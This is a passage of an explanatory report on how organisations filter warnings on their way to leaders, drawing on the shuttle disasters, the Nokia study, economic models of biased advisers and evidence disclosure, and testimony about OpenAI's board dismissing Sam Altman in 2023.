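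James Detert and Amy Edmondson looked for the beliefs behind such choices in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011). They began with interviews of nearly 200 people at a large technology company and followed these with surveys elsewhere. They found that many employees follow unspoken rules about speaking up, often without having seen anyone suffer for breaking them:

- Don't criticise something the boss may have helped to create.
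- Don't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Expect speaking up to harm your career.

People who held these beliefs more strongly reported keeping quiet more, even after the researchers allowed for other explanations, such as how approachable the boss was. The surveys relied on self-reports, so they can't establish that the beliefs caused the silence.

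The rule about solid data is the most troublesome for AI safety because early warnings rarely come with solid data. A tester who notices one strange transcript might need weeks to find out whether it means anything, and by then the company may have released the model. The rule sounds like good practice, and managers often teach it on purpose.

Tourish (2007), in *The dynamics of upward communication in organisations*, found in 105 interviews at four organisations in Scotland that the strongest influences on what staff told their superiors were silence, cynicism and the habit of agreeing with the boss's opinions. Habitual agreement is especially hard for superiors to detect, because a chief executive who might wonder what people are thinking in a silent meeting probably won't wonder when everyone agrees.

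Fear can also affect several levels of a company at once. Timo Vuori and Quy Huy interviewed 76 managers, engineers and outside experts for *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016), a study of how Nokia, once the largest maker of mobile phones, lost the smartphone market to Apple and others between 2005 and 2010. Nokia's top managers feared competitors and investors, so they pushed for faster results without fully explaining how serious the outside threat was. The middle managers feared their superiors and one another, so they kept quiet about delays and promised more than they could deliver. The top managers, many of whom lacked the technical background to see through the optimism, thought Nokia's software was in better shape than it was.

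These interviews took place after the outcome was known, and people may remember themselves as more frightened, and less mistaken, than they were. Nokia also had other problems, including an ageing operating system that any management would have struggled to fix. Still, Vuori and Huy explain, as the surveys do not, how pressure from the top can produce false good news that then justifies more pressure. Chief executives of AI companies racing each other have similar reasons to push their staff.

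### Challenger

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had feared this. In a teleconference the evening before, they recommended against launching with the seals colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, challenged the evidence. Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it privately, during which a senior executive told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections.

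Launch approval at NASA passed from the contractors to Marshall, then to the shuttle programme office in Houston, and finally to the agency's headquarters. News of the dispute over launching Challenger got no further than Marshall. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who gave the final approval did not know Thiokol had first recommended against launching. The commission thought those officials were highly unlikely to have launched if they had known all the facts.

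Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the lowest ones. At 1 in 100,000, Feynman noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which was close to the engineers' estimates.

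Feynman spoke to a fairly small number of people. One well-known comparison of managers' and engineers' estimates of the shuttle's safety covers only the main engines and comes from a single meeting with three engineers and their manager. Feynman offered two explanations for the gap between the estimates. Managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, or they might have believed their own figure, which would imply an astonishing lack of communication with their engineers. Only the second explanation would be an example of bad news weakening on its way up the hierarchy.

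The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records for years and, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), disputed the idea that managers had hidden or ignored a known danger. She writes that engineers first found gas damage to an O-ring after a flight in 1981, though the design did not allow for any. They studied the damage, decided that there was still a margin of safety, and recommended flying. They did the same when worse damage appeared, and each safe landing seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. People at several levels knew about the damage, but it had come to seem normal.

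Some of the record supports Vaughan. In August 1985, five months before the Challenger accident, Marshall and Thiokol staff briefed NASA headquarters on the O-ring damage in some detail but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Headquarters had at least a good part of the evidence when it let flights continue.

The filtering account better fits the night before the launch. Thiokol's engineers did not think a launch in such cold was normal, and their objection never reached the people who could have acted on it. Vaughan's account fits the preceding years and helps explain why the engineers lost the argument. They had accepted earlier flights with damaged seals, and now had to show why this one was different. NASA's managers had in effect asked them to prove that the launch was unsafe, when the usual practice was to prove it safe.

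The engineers' analysis was also flawed. Participants in the teleconference compared temperatures only among flights with damaged seals, where the pattern was weak. When the commission later included the undamaged flights, it found that all four launches at 63°F or below had shown damage, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. An official in Washington could have read everything Thiokol sent that night and still not have seen how strong the evidence was.

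The remedy depends on which account is right. If warnings get lost on the way up, a leader needs shorter or additional channels. If people at every level have got used to the danger, more channels will carry the same reassuring message, and the leader needs either an outsider who still notices the danger or a written limit that the company set in advance, which works only if nobody moves it. Thiokol's engineers and NASA's managers moved theirs a little at a time, justifying each step on technical grounds. An AI company could do the same if it releases one worrying model after another without disaster.

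### Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on February 1, 2003, and another seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch 16 days earlier and struck the left wing. The board that investigated the accident found that foam had come loose on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures. As with the O-rings, engineers had not designed the shuttle to withstand foam strikes, and managers had come to treat them as a maintenance problem.

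While Columbia was in orbit, engineers from NASA and its contractors tried to work out how badly the foam had damaged the wing. Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of information, analysed one of the slides they used to present their results for the investigators. According to its title, test data indicated "conservatism", which a reader would take to mean that the analysis erred on the side of safety. The last and least prominent line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the test, so the foam that hit Columbia had 640 times the volume of any in the test data. The investigators thought a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that lives were at risk.

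The engineers included the crucial fact in their briefing, but in the smallest type and below a heading that suggested the opposite. A manager then summarised the briefing aloud for the team in charge of the mission. That team heard the conclusion, that the foam posed no danger to Columbia's return, but little of the uncertainty. March and Simon had described something very close to this 45 years earlier.

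Both shuttle inquiries, like the study of Nokia, started from a known disaster, and hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they did at the time. The managers who thought that foam was harmless could cite more than a hundred earlier flights as evidence. A fairer test of the filtering account would also count the objections that managers overruled before flights that landed safely, and the warnings that got through and stopped a launch. Unlike the survey researchers, though, the shuttle investigators could compare what people wrote at the time with what their superiors heard.

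One such document is an email by Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the work on the foam. The engineers had asked for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, and managers had refused, partly because the engineers could not show that they needed the pictures. Without the pictures, they had no way to show it. Rocha wrote that the refusal was wrong and bordered on irresponsible, and cited the NASA safety posters that urged staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He showed the email to a colleague but never sent it to the managers, and later explained that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

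## What can a leader infer from an adviser with different interests?

Staff who recommend releasing an AI model may want the release more than the chief executive does, perhaps because their reputations depend on it, while safety staff may want it less. Since the early 1980s, economists have worked out how much an adviser can convey to a leader when the two want somewhat different things. In their simplest models, much of what the adviser knows fails to reach the leader, even though nobody is frightened or careless and the leader knows exactly which way the adviser leans.

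### Advice that nobody can check

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) studies what economists now call *cheap talk*: advice that takes no effort or expense to give and that the leader can't verify. Examples include "This looks safe enough to me" and, often, an expert's opinion that testers tried hard enough to draw out what a model can do.

Suppose an AI model's safety is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Only the adviser knows the number. The leader chooses a release pace, also from 0 to 1, and wants it to equal the safety number. The adviser wants the pace to be 0.05 above the safety number. Each person's loss is the square of the gap between the actual pace and the one they wanted, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

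If the leader took reports at face value, the adviser would add 0.05 to every number. The leader would expect this and subtract 0.05, so the adviser would add 0.10, and before long the leader could learn nothing from exact numbers. Broad categories can still be informative, because an adviser who wants to exaggerate has to move up a whole category, which may raise the leader's estimate more than the adviser wants.

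Each category must be 4b wider than the one below it, where b is the adviser's bias. The leader responds to each category with the pace at its midpoint. At the border between two categories the adviser must have no reason to prefer either, so the pace the adviser wants there must be halfway between the two midpoints. If the border is at x and the categories have widths w₁ and w₂, the halfway point is x + (w₂ − w₁)/4. The adviser wants x + b, so w₂ − w₁ must equal 4b, which is 0.2 in this example. Three categories fill the range if the lowest is about 0.13 wide, which puts the cut-offs at about 0.13 and 0.47. Four don't fit, since the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2.

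The same reasoning works in reverse for an adviser who wants a pace 0.05 slower than the leader does.

| Adviser's message | Eager adviser: true safety | Leader's pace | Cautious adviser: true safety | Leader's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low safety | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Medium safety | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| High safety | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

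An eager adviser's assurances of high safety are their least precise messages, because they give the same praise to a model with a safety level of 0.48 as to one at 0.98. Their warnings are precise, because they give them only when things are bad. The reverse is true of a cautious adviser, whose approval is precise but whose warnings are vague. This is a problem for a safety team with a reputation for caution, because leaders can't tell from its warnings alone whether a model is moderately flawed or disastrous.

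Small differences in bias matter a good deal. With a bias of 0.01, the adviser's reports can distinguish seven categories, but with a bias of 0.1 they can distinguish only two. At 0.25 or above they can't distinguish even two, so the leader learns nothing.

The vagueness hurts the adviser as well. With three categories the eager adviser's average loss is about 0.018. An adviser who could somehow commit to telling the exact truth, and whom the leader believed, would lose only 0.0025. And three categories is the best case. There is always another stable outcome in which the leader ignores the adviser and the adviser, knowing this, says nothing meaningful. A leader who has decided that the safety team always cries wolf may be stuck in it. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found mistakes in the original proof that advice takes this form, and repaired it.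 The theorem stands.)

People in laboratory experiments are more honest than the theory predicts. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, had subjects play a version of the game for money. Advice became less informative as interests diverged, as Crawford and Sobel predicted, but advisers revealed more than predicted and the people they advised relied more on what they said. Average earnings were still close to the prediction. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar excess honesty among Taiwanese subjects. So a leader can probably learn more from a slightly biased adviser than the table suggests, though an employee may have more to lose by being candid, such as a launch, than the few dollars at stake in the lab.

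Crawford and Sobel's adviser also knows the answer without any effort, whereas testers have to decide how hard to look. In Pei (2015), *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, the adviser chooses what to study and has to work to learn it. Such an adviser has no reason to look for details they would then withhold, so the leader learns less because the adviser studies less, not because the adviser withholds anything. This may be the worse problem for an AI company. A board that suspects withholding can demand the files, but if nobody ran a more thorough test, the files will contain no results from it.

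### Agreeing with the boss

An adviser with no stake in the decision may still shade the report if the leader judges the adviser's work by whether it sounds right. Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) shows how this can happen in a firm where everyone is rational. The firm wants staff to put effort into finding things out but has no objective measure of how well they did, so supervisors compare the staff's findings with their own information. Staff who have some idea of what their supervisor thinks then do better by moving their reports towards that view.

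Say a chief executive remarks that a model is probably about 0.8 safe, and a tester's results point to 0.4. If both sources are equally good, the best estimate is their average, 0.6, and the tester reports that. The chief executive takes the report as an independent opinion, averages it with the original 0.8, and arrives at 0.7. This final estimate gives three quarters of the weight to the chief executive's first impression and one quarter to the tests.

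A leader who knew exactly how far the tester had moved toward the leader's opinion could correct for it, but in practice leaders don't know how much of their opinion the tester had picked up beforehand. This is one reason staff might habitually agree with their leaders, as Tourish found in Scottish organisations, even if nobody is cowardly. It also suggests that leaders should keep their opinions to themselves until they have heard from staff.

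Prendergast concluded that firms may do better not to tie pay to performance in such jobs, since weaker incentives leave people freer to be honest. But Ewerhart and Schmitz show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can get both effort and honesty from the worker, so the trade-off is avoidable. This is less reassuring for staff whose manager decides promotions on a general impression, which is far from the kind of contract Ewerhart and Schmitz describe.

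Advisers who share nearly all of a leader's aims can still give distorted advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who, like the leader, wants the best project chosen, but who doesn't care what the leader could gain by choosing none. The adviser tends to recommend the project that looks better at first sight, even when another would be better for both adviser and leader. A safety team might likewise propose a familiar safeguard that executives will readily fund, instead of a less familiar one that would work better, because it fears that executives would reject the less familiar one and fund neither.

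### Evidence that staff can show or hide

Much of what testers have is evidence that other people can check, such as transcripts, scores and working exploits, rather than cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* uses this distinction to divide most of the theory into models where advisers can say anything and models where they can withhold evidence but can't lie about it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately began the second family in 1981.

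Grossman and Milgrom concluded that all the evidence should come out. Suppose test results run from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe), all equally likely, and every team wants its model to look safe. If all teams stayed silent, the leader would assume an average of 3, so teams with a 4 or 5 would show their results. The leader would then assume an average of 2 for the silent teams, so teams with a 3 would show theirs. The average for the remaining teams would be 1.5, so teams with a 2 would show theirs too. Only teams with a 1 would stay silent, and the leader would correctly infer their result from their silence.

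Inferring bad news from an adviser's silence depends on the leader knowing that results exist. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the accounting scholar Ronald Dye argued that company managers can hold back information such as earnings forecasts because a manager may have nothing to disclose and can't prove it. Managers with bad news can then hide among those with no news.

The effect is large even when evidence usually exists. Go back to safety spread evenly from 0 to 1, and suppose there is an 80% chance that the team has test results. The team will hide anything that looks worse than silence. If t is the leader's estimate on hearing nothing, t has to satisfy

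t = (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × t × t/2) / (0.2 + 0.8t),

which gives t ≈ 0.31. The team therefore hides every result below 0.31. The leader hears nothing about 45% of the time, and in a little over half of those cases the team is sitting on a bad result. Reading silence as 0.31 is unfair to teams that have no results, whose models average 0.5, and far too kind to teams that are hiding something, whose models average about 0.15.

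If the chance that the team has evidence rises to 99%, the team hides only results below about 0.09. A leader therefore benefits from finding out which tests have been run, even without seeing the results. Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, similarly concludes that a firm withholds less when investors are more likely to know whether it has received information.

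A duty to share test results can also discourage staff from running tests, because they would have to hand over whatever they find. The economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite made this point about sellers and product quality in 1985.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested Grossman and Milgrom's prediction in its simplest form. According to the 2018 working-paper version, 324 people played 45 rounds. In each round, the sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it or stayed silent, and the receiver then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. Everyone knew that the sender had seen the number, so senders didn't have Dye's excuse for silence.

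Senders revealed more than 90% of 4s and 5s and more than 80% of 3s, but only 44.5% of 2s and 11% of 1s. In theory they should have revealed every 2. But receivers who heard nothing guessed about 2.25 on average, when they should have guessed 1, so a sender with a 2 did better by keeping quiet.

Many people who shrewdly hid low numbers as senders were trusting as receivers. Taking turns in both roles didn't fix this, so a chief executive who once worked as a tester may be no more suspicious of silence than one who didn't. Telling people the true number after every round did help, and by the end of those sessions they played as the theory predicts. Giving them overall statistics late in the session wasn't enough. Executives seldom get anything like round-by-round feedback. When a team stays silent and the release goes well, nobody tells the chief executive afterwards what the team knew.

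### Two advisers who disagree

In 2001, Vijay Krishna and John Morgan extended the cheap talk model to two advisers who both know the truth and speak to the leader one after the other. If both are biased in the same direction, the leader does just as well by asking only the less biased one. Hearing both always helps when their biases are opposed. A single round of advice still doesn't reveal everything they know, but letting them rebut each other can.

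Opposed advisers are more obviously useful when they have evidence to show. In the example with an 80% chance of test results, no result stays hidden if a cautious adviser sees the same results as the eager team. The team shows any result that looks better than silence would, and the adviser shows any that looks worse. A second eager team would add nothing, because it would hide the same results as the first. If the cautious adviser learns of the results only half the time, the leader still misses a bad result in about 15% of all cases, down from about 25% without that adviser. A critic outside the company who sees only the published summary can't reveal anything the summary leaves out.

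Somebody also has to find the evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers people who gather evidence and whose rewards depend on what the leader decides. Suppose a company asks one analyst to look for reasons both to speed up a release and to delay it. If the analyst finds good arguments on both sides, the leader is in the same position as if the analyst had found nothing. An analyst who has found one argument therefore has little reason to keep looking. Giving each side to a different advocate avoids this problem, but each advocate then has a reason to hide whatever helps the other side, so the leader needs both to be competent.

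Other results on competing advisers are mixed. Gentzkow and Kamenica found that more competition among persuaders can't reduce the information revealed, but they assumed that persuaders choose which tests to run and can't hide the results. In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, a leader who has to delegate the task to one of two experts prefers experts who are equally biased in the same direction to experts with opposite biases. In an experiment by Minozzi and Woon (2016), *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, two rival advisers exaggerated more and more over time until communication broke down. Their leader, unlike Krishna and Morgan's, didn't know which way each adviser was biased. Opposed advisers probably work best when the leader knows what each wants and can ask for documents.

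### Who really decides

A leader who can't learn everything a subordinate knows may do better to let the subordinate decide. In the example with the eager adviser, the leader's average loss is 0.083 with no advice and 0.016 with the best possible advice. It would be only 0.0025 if the leader handed over the decision and accepted a pace 0.05 too fast. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Wouter Dessein, 2002) showed that this holds more widely, as long as the conflict isn't too large compared with the leader's uncertainty. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the leader worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

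Leaders often hand over decisions without meaning to. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a leader and a subordinate each investigate possible projects, and each may or may not learn how good the projects are. The leader picks the project they like best if they are informed, and otherwise approves whatever an informed subordinate suggests, for fear of picking something worse.

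As an invented example, suppose a chief executive has formal authority over every decision but learns enough to make only one in ten, while staff learn enough to make nine in ten. The chief executive then decides 10% of the time. Staff in effect decide the 81% of cases where they know enough and the chief executive doesn't (0.9 × 0.9). In the remaining 9%, nobody knows enough to act. Deimen and Szalay get a stronger result, in which the informed side gets its way whoever has formal authority. In their model, the informed division honestly reports its conclusions but not the observations behind them, much as in March and Simon's account of how doubts are lost as information is passed on.

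Aghion and Tirole argue that subordinates have more real authority when their leader is overloaded or has to decide quickly, because the leader then checks less. They remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp them. A subordinate who favours a different project from the leader might delay a proposal to leave less time for questions, although an alert leader could treat lateness as a warning.

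In the model, subordinates may also hold information that would make the leader's own investigation easier, and they choose whether to share it. Suppose they expect to identify their favourite project 90% of the time. They do better by keeping quiet if an informed leader's choice would give them, on average, 60% of that project's benefit, and by sharing the information if it would give them 95%. A subordinate whom the leader can't overrule always gains from an informed leader.

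Aghion and Tirole warn that closer checking can discourage staff, who put less effort into finding good projects if they expect the boss to overrule them. They conclude that a firm does best when its leaders are somewhat overloaded. But they also say that closer checking simply improves behaviour when everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement. Hiding a bad test result seems more like embezzlement than like failing to find a good project, so their case for overloaded leaders is weak when it comes to safety evidence.

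### Poor fits with AI companies

In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, an uninformed leader approves the subordinate's proposals because even a project that suits only the subordinate does the leader no harm. Releasing a dangerous AI model would harm the leader. In a footnote, they consider a case in which one of the possible projects is harmful. If the subordinate has checkable evidence, the leader can refuse to approve anything until that evidence shows that the proposed project isn't the harmful one. A board with no technical knowledge could adopt the same rule, although it would still need someone to judge whether the evidence ruled out harm.

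Squared losses are a bad fit for similar reasons. Under them, a release that is too slow is exactly as bad as one that is too fast by the same amount, and the case for handing the decision to the adviser depends on this symmetry. If going slightly too fast could be catastrophic, an adviser who always wants to go slightly faster is a poor choice of decision-maker, and Dessein's argument against vetoes is much weaker.

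Leaders also may not know which way their advisers lean. A safety researcher may worry about catastrophe and also own shares in the company. Suppose a leader thinks an adviser is cautious, hears the adviser report "high safety", and sets a pace of 0.93. If the adviser is actually eager and uses the phrase as eager advisers do, the right pace is 0.73 on average and could be as low as 0.47.

Most of these theories also assume that somebody knows how safe the model is, but for a frontier model, perhaps nobody does. Two honest advisers can therefore disagree, and a leader who relies too heavily on these theories may attribute their disagreement to bias.

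The theory of disclosure assumes that anyone who is shown evidence can understand it. This is reasonable when the evidence is a number from 1 to 5. But a minister who can't understand the evidence alone needs someone to explain it, and the explanation is cheap talk again, because the minister can't verify it.

Most of these models also cover a single decision, while real advisers and leaders deal with each other repeatedly. An adviser who expects to be found out has a reason to be honest, and staff also have professional standards, which may partly explain why people in experiments reveal more than the models predict. But an adviser can build a reputation for honesty only if the leader eventually learns the truth. If an AI model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a disaster, an adviser who calls it perfectly safe will look right 99 times out of 100.

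## What was OpenAI's board told before it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023?

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, held two of the six board seats. The other four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They said publicly that they dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which had hindered the board's work (Fortune, 2023). Within five days, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and only D'Angelo among the four kept a seat.

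The board gave no examples at the time. Most of what outsiders know comes from an interview Toner gave in 2024 and from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's shift from charity to profit-making that went to trial in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who brought the suit, co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor. Witnesses in the case testified under oath, which gives their accounts more weight than an interview. But they were recalling events from at least two years earlier, and Musk's lawyers, who requested much of the evidence, wanted Altman removed.

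### What the directors say they missed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Toner says the directors found out from Twitter. She made the claim on a podcast, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024), and repeated it under oath in 2026. McCauley also testified that Altman had not told the board, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Shivon Zilis, another former director, recalled the board's "extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis's account is weaker evidence because she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

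The claim is probably true, but it may not mean much by itself. OpenAI launched ChatGPT quietly, as a chat window for a kind of model that software developers could already use, so an honest executive might have thought it too minor for the board. Toner's reason for not being surprised is more worrying. Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that she was "used to the board not being very informed about things".

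Toner's most important claim about safety is that Altman several times gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. She said in the podcast that directors could therefore hardly know how well those processes worked or what needed to change. She did not say in the podcast which processes she meant or what Altman had got wrong, so listeners could not check the claim.

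Toner also said that Altman had not disclosed his involvement with OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had lied to other directors to get her off the board. She said he did this after she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that rated Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). McCauley testified that Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley intended to remove Toner.

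At least one other director, Sutskever, had in fact wanted Toner to leave the board. He testified that he thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a board member, and that at one point he had supported her leaving.

### A model and a safety review

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. A lawyer asked her whether what Altman had said was true, and she answered "No", according to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. She had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior executive who had joined as the company's top lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review.

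Murati knows what Altman and Kwon each told her, but she did not describe hearing what Kwon had told Altman. If Kwon had been vague, or Altman had heard what he hoped to hear, their accounts would have differed in the same way without either of them lying.

The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, because a lawyer used that name when questioning Sutskever about what he had written on the same dispute. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. If Murati was testifying about the same model, her testimony contradicts Molo's claim.

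The incident is therefore better evidence that a senior executive could not rely on Altman's word about a safety rule than that an unreviewed model reached the public, which it supports only weakly. Because Murati worked with both Altman and Kwon, she could ask Kwon and find out that Altman's assurance was unreliable. A director who heard the same assurance would have had little reason to ask anyone else.

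### Fifty-two pages, mostly from one source

According to Toner, the decision to dismiss Altman began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever then talked to the three independent directors, who did not work for the company, and they asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman.

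Sutskever also wrote a memo about Brockman, which the board read before the dismissal. According to MLex (2025), a judge confirmed in October 2025 that Sutskever had to hand over the memo for Musk's lawsuit.

According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's first memo came from Murati. Sutskever also claimed in the memo that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. He did not check it with Lightcap, nor did he talk to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo. He had fully believed Murati, and when a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, he replied that it hadn't occurred to him.

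Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he still didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He had come to see secondhand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

Documents from the time are usually better evidence than later memories. This one reliably shows what the directors read, but it is much less reliable about what Altman did, except where a screenshot shows his own words.

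McCauley testified that the board had also heard concerns from senior leaders and reports of a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. The executives named in press reports of the trial are Sutskever and Murati. Murati told the court that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another. This could describe a deliberate liar or a manager who dislikes conflict and tells people what they want to hear.

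| Claim | Kind of evidence | How the witnesses know |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody told the board about ChatGPT before its launch | Interview with Toner; sworn testimony from Toner, McCauley and Zilis | They were directors at the time |
| Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes | Interview with Toner | First-hand, but she gave no details |
| Altman did not disclose his role in the start-up fund | Interview with Toner; McCauley's testimony about possible conflicts of interest | First-hand |
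| Altman misreported the lawyers' view of a safety review | Murati's sworn testimony; Sutskever's memo | Murati spoke to both men; Sutskever relied on Murati |
| Altman lied to directors during the dispute over Toner's seat | Interview with Toner; press account of McCauley's testimony | McCauley knew her own intentions; both presumably heard the rest from colleagues |
| Altman habitually lied to his executives | Sutskever's memo; sworn testimony from Sutskever and Murati | Partly first-hand, though much of the memo is secondhand |

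### Altman's answer

Altman denies the central accusation. In court, he would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and he attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted him as saying he was "not trying to deceive the board".

Altman could be right about his intentions and the directors could still be right that he was not candid, because people can leave things out without meaning to mislead. The board would have been equally uninformed either way, but its best response would have depended on his intent. Clear rules on what management must report can fix carelessness, but a dishonest chief executive can still put false information in the required reports.

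Evidence at the trial also raised doubts about the witnesses' neutrality. Sutskever testified that, on the weekend after the dismissal, the board discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He remembered Toner as the director who most supported the idea. Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI when he testified, and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. These ties make his criticism of Altman somewhat more believable, and are a reason to be more careful with his criticism of the board.

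Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair after the dismissal, replied publicly to Toner on OpenAI's behalf. He said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject, and pointed out that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. In the remarks Bloomberg quoted, Taylor did not dispute that the board had learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, or that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety.

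Staff overwhelmingly supported Altman, and people who work for a chief executive often know things that directors don't, but employees also had reasons to sign that had little to do with his honesty. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to a court report carried by Sarkari Forms. Sutskever signed too, to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati also wanted Altman to stay, and feared that the company would fall apart. Both executives behind the memo therefore backed Altman within days, although neither withdrew the complaints when they later testified.

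### What the WilmerHale review found

The new board set up a committee of Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, to oversee a review of the dismissal. They chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it, as OpenAI (2023) announced that December. Over three months the firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the review.

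Some of WilmerHale's findings favour Altman. The firm concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to answer their concerns.

The review found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement had accurately described their reasons. Taylor told reporters that it had also found they acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

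In his reply to Toner, Taylor relied on the finding that the board did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. Toner largely agrees. She has rejected the theory that a technical breakthrough frightened the board, and says the directors acted because they could no longer believe what Altman told them, including about safety processes.

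A finding about the directors' motives also does not show whether their complaints were accurate. According to OpenAI's summary, trust between Altman and the board broke down, but the summary does not address whether Altman had given the board false information or whether Murati's account was correct. The full report might answer both questions, but OpenAI has not published it. PYMNTS reported that Musk's lawyers called the company's version of the findings one-sided and asked the court to keep the findings from the jury. The judge granted part of the request.

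There is some reason to question the committee's independence as well as the summary. Altman testified that he had agreed to return only if the old board was replaced by one that "would work with me". Taylor and Summers joined under that arrangement. But Sutskever, who had less reason than most to defend them, said he knew of nothing that cast doubt on their independence.

D'Angelo had received Sutskever's memo and taken part in the dismissal, but he was still a director in March 2024, when the board unanimously backed Altman. This is perhaps the best evidence in Altman's favour. D'Angelo may have decided that the accusations were wrong or exaggerated, or that removing Altman again would do more harm than keeping him.

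### The verdict against Musk

On May 18, 2026, the jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The judge then dismissed the case (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

The verdict doesn't show what the board knew in 2023, because jurors could have believed everything Toner and Murati said and still found that Musk had missed the deadline to sue. Even a ruling on the substance of his claims would mainly have decided whether OpenAI had wronged him by moving away from its charitable purpose. Musk's lawyers brought up the dismissal to attack Altman's credibility, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

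### Why the directors struggled to check

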